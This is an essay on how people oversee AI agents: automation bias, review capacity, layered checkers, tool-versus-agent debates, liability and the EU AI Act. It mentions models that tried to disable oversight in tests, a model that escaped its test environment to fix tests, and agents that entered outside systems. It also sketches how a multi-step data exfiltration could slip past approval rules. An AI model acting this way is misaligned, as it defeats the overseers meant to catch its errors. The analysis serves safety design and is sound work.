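Since the merge, the team has also automated part of the search for bugs. A program feeds Bun unusual input around the clock and sends any failure to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix. By July this system had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed changes. People review each change before it is merged.

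## If no person operates the machine, is a person still needed?

People still review Claude's fixes for Bun, but in 2013 Floridi suggested that they might eventually have no part in such a process. His argument is roughly this:

1. Computers process data by themselves, so they can control their own behaviour.
2. A technology that controls its own behaviour can be the user of another technology.
3. Once people fully exploit this, technology can take the user's place everywhere.
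4. The human user is then redundant.

He adds that a world of mechanical engines would stop working once the last human had left the earth, but that people can already conceive of an automated computing system that "may not need human interactions at all in order to exist and grow".

A steam engine with a governor doesn't need anyone to regulate its speed, but it would stop if nobody brought coal or replaced worn parts. A data centre without people would also fail, because it needs electricity, cooling and new disks. Floridi's imagined system would last longer only if machines did the mining and repairs as well, as in his example of printers that build a colony on the Moon. The contrast between the steam engine and his system is therefore mostly about maintenance, and it matters little whether the user is a person or a program.

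The bigger gap is between steps 3 and 4. In Floridi's scheme, the user is whoever or whatever works a technology, and a person can stop being the user and still have other roles. He mentions large houses where servants had their own kitchens, stairs and corridors. A master who never entered the kitchen still ordered dinner, limited what the cook could spend, and paid for any fire damage.

### Five jobs that remain

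Suppose a supermarket chain lets software order its bread. Every night the software forecasts the next day's sales in each shop and sends orders to the bakeries, where other software schedules the ovens. Nobody operates any of this, but there are still five jobs to do.

The first is setting the goal. Ordering more bread means more waste but fewer empty shelves, so the chain has to decide how many wasted loaves it will accept to avoid disappointing one customer. A program could calculate that number from past profits, but only after someone had chosen profit as the goal. If a machine chose the final goal too, the bakeries might run perfectly without serving anyone's interests.

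The second job is authorising. Machines can already give other machines permission, but consent still has to come from people. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) describes a scheme in which cars request passage from a program that manages a road junction, and the program grants or refuses it. But if your neighbour's gardening robot tells yours that it may cut down your hedge, you haven't agreed to anything. Similarly, a program can check that an order stays within a spending limit, but the right to set the limit comes from the people whose money it is.

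Machines often do better than people at watching a system and stopping it, as the automatic five-second pause did in the 2010 crash. But automatic checks mostly catch problems that their designers expected. A limit on order size would block an order for a million loaves, but not a normal order for a shop that burned down yesterday. A manager who had heard about the fire would stop that order. A language model with access to the news might too, so people's advantage here is smaller than it used to be.

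People could probably give up maintenance with the least loss. Software already restarts failed servers, and coding agents repair programs, though a broken oven still needs a technician. People would still lose their knowledge of how the system works, which they would need if the repairing machine broke down.

The last job is answering for the result. Dodig-Crnkovic gives developers responsibility for the design, operators for running the system, and regulators for oversight. The machine has only "functional" responsibility, meaning it had a certain task. Identifying that task helps investigators trace a fault, but it doesn't compensate anyone. She says final moral and legal responsibility must stay with people and institutions. This is a demand about how a society should assign responsibility, and a society could fail to meet it.

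*Behind the Paper*, a short essay introducing an article on shared action between people and AI, argues that accountability can erode because roles become blurred. This could happen even if no one is removed. For example, the chain's data team might assume that the shop managers check the orders, while the managers assume that the data team does.

Better machines could take over most of the watching and maintenance, but not so easily the other three jobs, which depend on whose interests the system serves and who has the right to decide.

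### Does autonomy replace people or move them?

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) criticises the idea that a fully autonomous machine would make human involvement unnecessary. It distinguishes between two things people call autonomy, a machine's ability to manage by itself (self-sufficiency) and its freedom from outside control (self-directedness). Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA didn't fully trust their abilities and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

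Bradshaw and colleagues also reject what researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. A household robot may do many things by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor it and correct it, which takes different skills from the housework. They add David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", the principle that people use any improvement to work faster or do more, so their workload falls less than they expected.

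In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues make a similar case about armed forces. They argue that operators have to take on extra monitoring, so it is a myth that automation reduces the need for staff, requires less training or prevents errors. Two researchers worked on both articles, so the second is not independent support.

Their argument shows that automation changes people's work, but automation can still greatly reduce the number of people needed. According to figures from the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had about a dozen cars there for each of its remote assistants, and every car would otherwise have needed a driver. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some factory jobs.

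They also expected even the most intelligent machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, but language models have made this reason less convincing. The point about monitoring doesn't depend on it, since even a very general machine can be given the wrong goal.

### Four functions and ten levels

The best-known attempt to describe how people and machines share work is by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They start from a version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale:

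1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
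10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to overlook. Suppose a computer recommends closing a flood barrier while the operator is asleep. The barrier stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether an unnecessary closure is worse than a flood.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divide the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. At the flood barrier, instruments could read the tide and a program could forecast its height with hardly any human help. The program might then only suggest whether to close the gates (level 4), while motors did all the physical work. Giving the whole barrier a single level would be misleading.

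To choose a level of automation, they recommend that the designer first consider how it might affect the person's mental workload, understanding of the situation, complacency, and skills. The designer should then consider how reliable the automation is and how bad its mistakes could be.

Bradshaw and colleagues object that any such scale makes work look more orderly than it is. Many functions run at the same time, people and machines share them in ways that change from minute to minute, and it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. Giving four functions separate levels answers only part of this objection. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, share David Kaber's more empirical worry that models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems.

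At level 5, for example, the designer assumes that the operator's approval is meaningful, but the scale can't show whether the operator understood the recommendation or pressed the button out of habit.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard for people. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated normal operation and left the operator to take over when something went wrong. She observed that a designer may want to remove operators because they are unreliable, yet still leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

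Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. After months of only watching the system, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Emergencies also need more skill than normal work does. Bainbridge feared that the automatic plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

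Operators also need to know what is happening in the process. Those who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time.

Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that nobody can pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something where very little happens. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The decline is serious, but Bainbridge goes too far in calling such watching "impossible". An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because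 people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Her most serious objection is that the person monitoring the machine may be unable to judge its decisions. If the computer follows rules faster than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. If the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear how a person could use that same judgement to tell which decisions to accept. She concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

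This is true of some decisions, but checking can be much easier than doing. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute, including many who couldn't have solved it. Similarly, Bun's tests let Sumner check a translation that he couldn't have written himself in eleven days. Bainbridge's objection is strongest when there is no test for an answer, or when the person has only seconds to respond.

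Her practical advice follows from these difficulties. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Operators need regular practice, in a simulator if necessary. Operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most training, because they get so little experience of failure.

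She adds that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. This is a good reason to move human decisions away from crises, as the check that Knight Capital lacked would have done.

### How well do supervisors do?

Psychologists call people's tendency to rely on an automatic system instead of checking for themselves automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though they had learned that the gauges were always right.

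Experts make the same mistake, though students may be unusually easy to mislead. In 2023 a team led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed were AI suggestions. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from about 82 percent to 46 percent.

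The same problem affects public policy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely alone, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve every result. Others give an official the final say. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines the term.

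Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, tend to depart from an algorithm's advice, often to detain people it recommended releasing. Explaining how an algorithm works can increase people's trust in its wrong answers, and automation bias persists after training.

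He thinks such policies fail to help and also do harm. They make a faulty algorithm seem safe to use, and they shift the blame from the agency that bought it to an official with little power. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned supervision works, and get public approval before anyone uses it. People would then make the decision when they have time to think. But a committee can also approve a written justification without reading it, so his remedy needs testing as much as the policies he criticises.

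Some evidence suggests that human supervision can work. Green cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors of a child-welfare screening tool. Most of his examples also concern predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, which a judge can't check in advance. Supervision should be easier in programming, because a programmer can run code and see whether it works.

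### What happened to review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where programmers could do this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is added. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

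| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, but AI alone did not cause this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month and estimated the effect of AI at about 1.46 times. They warn that nobody assigned the tools at random.

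The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with no human review roughly tripled, from about 11% to about 32%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

The typical reviewer did no less than before, still commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work went to automatic reviewers or got a quick approval. This is a good example of the law of stretched systems.

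It is harder to tell whether the software got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes didn't lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught little that mattered. But developers can't reverse a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues note that their measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company they chose was also unusually favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

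*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. AI doesn't fully explain this low rate, because the same group's rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the survey could detect any AI use.

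*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the accepted changes people made with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. The contributors may still have checked their own changes carefully.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take 1,200 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. That makes 36,000 seconds, or ten hours of reviewing for every hour the agents run, so the company needs ten full-time reviewers who never take a break. In general, *a* actions an hour at *t* seconds each require

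*r* = *a* × *t* / 3,600

reviewers. If they alternate half an hour of reviewing with half an hour of other work, to stay alert, the company needs twenty. Twice as many agents would need twice as many reviewers, and much of the saving would disappear.

Thirty seconds is also optimistic. It may be enough to read a single command, but the typical pull request at He and colleagues' company had grown to 61 lines.

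The company has three obvious ways to save labour. To compare them, suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, which makes 1.2 harmful actions an hour.

#### Checking a sample

If reviewers check a random 5 percent of actions, they see 60 an hour, which takes half of one person's time. On average, they will see the first harmful action after about 17 hours, when the agents have taken 20 of them, and they still have to recognise it as harmful.

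Sampling is a good way to find out whether agents are getting better or worse, and it can catch a mistake they keep repeating. But it is a poor defence against an action that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes the only backup of a database, there is a 95 percent chance that the deletion isn't in the sample.

#### Approving only risky steps

Alternatively, the harness could stop the agents before certain actions, such as payments and deletions. If 24 actions an hour need approval and each gets five minutes, the company needs two reviewers. Each risky action gets ten times as much attention as in the original plan, at a fifth of the labour.

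Requiring a person to approve only risky actions is probably the best use of people's time when those actions are easy to recognise. But harm can come from several steps that each look harmless. An agent might copy a customer list, compress it, and upload it to an outside address as a "backup". A rule requiring approval for deletions would not stop this. And if 23 of 24 requests are fine, reviewers may start to approve them all from habit.

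#### Letting machines check machines

A program can check all 1,200 actions without getting tired. For example, Dodig-Crnkovic writes that financial supervisors increasingly use AI to look for market abuse by trading programs that also use machine learning. At He and colleagues' company, automatic review overtook human review within months.

Suppose the agents take about 29 harmful actions a day and a checker misses a tenth of them, so about three get through. If a second checker also misses a tenth, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only 1 percent get past both, or about one every three and a half days. But if both checkers use the same model, they may miss many of the same things, as Bun's AI reviewers did with one faulty line. In the worst case, the second checker catches nothing new and about three a day still get through.

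It therefore helps to combine different kinds of checker, such as a language model, a set of tests and a simple spending limit. The limit can't detect a subtle mistake, but it blocks any larger payment, however cleverly the request is worded.

### Who checks the last checker?

A checking machine can fail, so it seems to need a checker of its own, which needs another. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies to each one. The company has to stop adding checkers at some point. Two machines could check each other, but both could miss the same fault.

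A person at the end can test the checker instead of repeating all its work. They can plant harmful actions in a copy of the system and count how many the checker catches. Catching all of 100 is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the checker is perfect. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3 percent. With 29 harmful actions a day, nearly one a day could still get through. To be reasonably confident of fewer than one a month, the company would need about 2,600 planted actions without a miss.

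Planted tests also cover only the kinds of harm someone thought of. People outside the company may find the rest, for example when a customer complains that an order never arrived. These complaints are an independent check only if they reach someone who can stop the agents, not if the same system answers them automatically.

Testing a checker takes far fewer people than approving 1,200 actions an hour, and they can do it without hurrying, before the agents start. But a person still has to decide which actions count as harmful and how many misses are acceptable. One miss a month might be fine for bread orders but far too many for a hospital's prescriptions.

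## How much control should people keep, and what do the rules require?

A company has to ask whether it should run an agent at all before it works out how many of the agent's mistakes it can accept. Some researchers would ban the most autonomous systems. Others would let AI advise people but not act for them, while some legal scholars would let it act as long as a person or company is responsible for the result. Legislatures and courts have mostly let AI act too, usually without assuming that it is an agent in any demanding sense.

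### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades AI systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's text. At successively higher levels, the model's output determines which of several prewritten paths the program takes, which functions it runs, and whether it continues. At the top level, the model writes new code and the system runs it. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, think nobody should build systems that write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints".

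They set the limit at agents that write their own code because, at the lower levels, developers control all the code an agent can use. For example, a developer can leave out any function that contacts strangers, but an agent that writes its own code could create one itself.

They also reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys and research papers, and asked how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They concluded that risks to people increase as users give up more control. In their historical example, from 1980, computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good argument for a human check before any irreversible action, but it has little to do with whether a machine writes code.

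Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so their survey shows only which risks are plausible. They also say that some benefits, such as efficiency, may increase with autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their finding of "no clear benefit" from full autonomy.

A more serious problem is that Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at writing and running code. By their table, the agents that translated Bun were fully autonomous, even though Sumner supervised them closely. Yet an agent that can't write code could empty its user's bank account, a danger they mention themselves, if it had a payment function and permission to use it. Limiting what an agent can access would deal with both cases better than limiting whether it can write code. They could reply that an agent able to write code may get around such limits, and the agents that entered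 outside systems during tests in 2026 support this reply.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy, but they define it differently. They use a scale that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990, in which a level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. This is close to autonomy in the strong sense, so a coding agent wouldn't count as fully autonomous. Unlike a ban based on Mitchell and colleagues' table, a ban based on Zeigler's scale would affect few or none of the products that people already use every day.

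The most serious of the twelve arguments Adewumi and colleagues give is that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity. They cite tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight after testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Because the testers supplied the goal, the tests are better evidence that a system may resist control than that it sets its own goals.

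Several of their other arguments, such as those about bias, job losses and users' blind trust, apply just as much to systems at the lower levels. They also point out that the OECD's count of AI incidents stayed below 100 for seven years and then rose to over 600 from February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. But the OECD counts incidents that the media report, so part of the rise may reflect journalists' greater interest in AI.

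Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea that to be autonomous is to act on universal moral principles, so a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. They reply that people are autonomous and still start wars. This misses the point, because a Kantian would say that people who start unjust wars aren't acting autonomously. A simpler reply is that nobody knows how to build a machine that is autonomous in Kant's sense.

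The hardest part of their position to apply is the remedy, "responsible human oversight", because they leave developers and others to decide what that means in each case. They define full autonomy partly as the absence of such oversight, so two people could accept their conclusion and still disagree about whether any given machine is fully autonomous. The supervisors may also fail, as the students and radiologists did in the automation-bias experiments.

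### Could AI stay a tool?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed an institute that wanted to make a future superintelligent agent friendly to people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver still drives the car and can ignore the suggested route.

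Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first step, both calculate which action would best serve a given aim, based on the data they have. In the second, an agent carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action and its probable results. He thought programmers could nearly always separate these steps. A tool AI might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about.

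Some people had told him that rival teams would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He answered that teams that reckless would also skip the work of making an agent friendly, so the sensible response was to use security measures to stop them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up the machine's part can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the program can at most double the system's speed, while a competitor who removes the supervisor doesn't face that limit.

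Gwern adds that human involvement may stop improving the results. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

His other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. He also offers a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when to limit itself. The proof does not address safety.

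Later events support his economic argument more clearly. Language models became very capable just by learning to predict text, before they could do much by themselves. Companies then put them in harnesses because customers wanted the work done, not just described. This demand exposes the main weakness in Karnofsky's proposal, which is that if one programmer can replace "carry out the action" with "show the action to the user", another can change it back.

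A user might even do so on the tool's advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool AI looking for the best plan has to consider all of its user's resources, including the AI itself. A baker who asks how to handle overnight orders with a staff of three may get the sound advice to let the software place the orders. The tool can give this advice without wanting anything, despite the essay's title.

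*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its evidence includes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But the testers had given that model a goal and the means to run commands, so the case is stronger evidence that agents may exceed their limits than that a system that can only display answers would become an agent.

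#### Newer versions of the idea

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. Each service would have a narrow job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. That would limit what any one system can do, though someone could still connect the services in a chain that runs without people.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers also suggested using Scientist AI to check each action an AI agent proposed. It would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit that people had set.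 If the limit was 1 in 1,000, for example, a deletion with an estimated risk of 1 in 500 wouldn't go ahead.

This version assumes that people will build agents, so it partly answers Gwern. But a guard that blocks actions by itself is an automaton and no longer a tool in the strict sense. It is also only as good as its estimates, and nobody has yet shown that such a system could be reliable enough to guard a very capable agent.

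*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defends tool AI with an idea from the social critic Ivan Illich. Illich distinguished convivial tools, which people can control and which make them more independent, from industrial tools, which make people dependent. O'Neill and colleagues think AI can be convivial when people use specialised systems to solve particular problems, but not when it makes decisions for them in ways that reduce their autonomy.

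O'Neill and colleagues also answer the economic argument. Gwern assumes that competition will continue, but they want to change the economy that rewards it, for instance by converting the main AI laboratories into non-profit bodies with collective ownership. They could be right that this would reduce the pressure to build agents, but it is a much larger project than regulating AI, and it would have to include countries that compete militarily.

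Illich's test also doesn't match the distinction between tools and agents very well. A washing machine runs unattended and leaves its owner free to do something else, but a chat model that only answers questions may leave a student unable to write a letter without it. Someone who cares about dependence has to look at the effect on the user, whether or not the system acts by itself.

### Letting agents act if someone answers for them

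Kolt takes a third approach, treating AI agents as actors and borrowing ideas from the law on human agents. Kolt thinks AI agents raise the same four problems that human agents pose for their principals, the people they work for. An agent may know things the principal doesn't, go beyond its authority, serve someone else's interests, or pass the work on to other agents. For example, a shopping agent from a profit-making company might favour that company's partners without its user noticing.

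Kolt doesn't claim that AI agents are legally agents, and he warns against applying agency law mechanically. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who pointed out that under this rule operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". For example, a shop would be in a better legal position if it turned off every approval prompt than if it kept them on.

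Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Suppose a coding agent deletes a shop's customer records. The shop could have kept a backup, the maker of the harness could have required approval for deletions, and the developer of the model may have seen the same mistake in its safety tests. Each might owe part of the compensation. Kolt also thinks a principal's duty to select, train and supervise a human agent carefully could have an equivalent for AI. He discusses proposals for identifying agents and logging what they do, which would help investigators find out what happened.

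The law usually limits negligence to foreseeable harm, so too many people may escape liability if an agent's behaviour is hard to predict. The law also holds specialists to a higher standard than generalists. If it did the same for AI, well-resourced companies might avoid making specialised medical or legal agents and leave them to companies that make worse ones.

Liability also has a limit that better drafting can't remove, because it works by making someone pay, usually after the harm is done. A small company whose agent caused a billion dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and no payment would reverse a death. Compulsory insurance would help cover damage the company couldn't pay for. For harm that nobody can repair, the proposals to restrict agents beforehand have a stronger case than liability does.

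### What the European Union requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The system may adapt after people start using it, but it doesn't have to. The Act's introductory notes exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so an ordinary payroll program isn't AI under the Act. The notes explain autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement, which is operational autonomy. A chat model and a coding agent both fit the definition, and the Act has no separate category for agents.

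Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and safety components in products such as lifts. A coding agent that repairs a web page usually isn't high-risk. The table goes through the article's clauses, mostly using the example of a bank's system for scoring loan applicants.

| Clause | What it requires | Example |
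|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The maker designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. | Loan officers have a screen that displays the system's scores. |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. | Officers look for discrimination as well as bad debts. |
| 14(3) | Oversight fits the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. The maker builds the measures in, specifies them for the organisation using the system, or does both. | Automatic rejection calls for stronger measures than a score that an officer considers. |
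| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and can notice when something is wrong. | They know that it was trained on few self-employed applicants. |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias. | The system's instructions warn officers against approving scores from habit. |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly. | They know that a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70 percent chance of repayment. |
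| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or can ignore, override or reverse its output. | An officer lends to someone the system rejected. |
| 14(4)(e) | They can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. | Unfinished applications go to an officer and don't disappear. |
| 14(5) | If a system identifies people remotely by their bodies, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. | Two guards check a face match at a stadium. |

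Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it can be enough to have someone on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. Most of the article covers the oversight that the maker must make possible. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 can look adequate on paper even if overseers catch very little. Clause 4(b), on awareness of automation bias, is the clearest example, since knowing about the bias doesn't cure it. How demanding the article is will depend largely on whether courts read "effectively" in the first clause to mean that a maker needs evidence that overseers can catch mistakes, or decide that a screen and a stop button are enough. The requirement of a safe state is sensible, because a machine that simply stops can be dangerous,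 like the taxis that blocked streets in San Francisco.

The EU planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and lending, and a year later to AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. At the end of 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

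O'Neill and colleagues quote the Act's statement that AI should be "a tool for people", which is about whose interests AI should serve. The Act doesn't limit AI to tools in the strict sense, because its definition allows for systems that run without a person directing them.

### Contracts and promises made by software

American law has used the term "electronic agent" since well before modern AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines it as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knows about it. If a supermarket's software orders 500 loaves and a bakery's software accepts, the supermarket can't refuse to pay just because none of its employees knew about the order.

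According to the official commentary, an electronic agent is, despite its name, a tool of the person who uses it. That person is generally responsible for the results because, in the commentary's view, the program has no will of its own. But the drafters recognized that AI might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

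The Act also protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a program. A customer who types 100 instead of 10, and gets no chance to correct it, can cancel the order by promptly reporting the mistake, as long as they return what they received and haven't benefited from it. If a program orders 100 loaves when its owner needed 10, no similar rule applies, and the owner has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which judges developed for people.

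In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, and linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the journey. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused to give him the reduction.

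Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

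The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only produced text, and it was in use before ChatGPT came out. Still, Air Canada's argument came close to the "agency washing" that Timaite and Castelle warn about, and the tribunal could reject it without examining how the chatbot worked, because the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website.

### Weapons and meaningful human control

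Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets. The phrase became popular after the campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013, but it was vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions to make it more precise:

- Tracking. The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
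- Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

A landmine can meet the second condition without the first. The officer who had it laid may know exactly what it does and accept responsibility, but the mine explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. Another weapon might meet the first condition but not the second, because it reliably spares civilians but nobody in the unit using it understands when it would fail.

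These conditions don't require a person to approve each attack. A soldier who approves twenty targets a minute is in the loop but can't consider the reasons for or against any of them. A defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself might meet both conditions better, if its designers and commanders understood it well and kept it away from airliners.

This is an advantage if the aim is to judge whether control is real, but it worries people who want a human behind every decision to kill. Tracking is also hard to test for, because commanders, lawyers and engineers may have conflicting reasons, and nobody can try out a neural network in every situation a war might produce. Adewumi and colleagues cite the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey's more concrete demand that people keep the power to suspend an attack.

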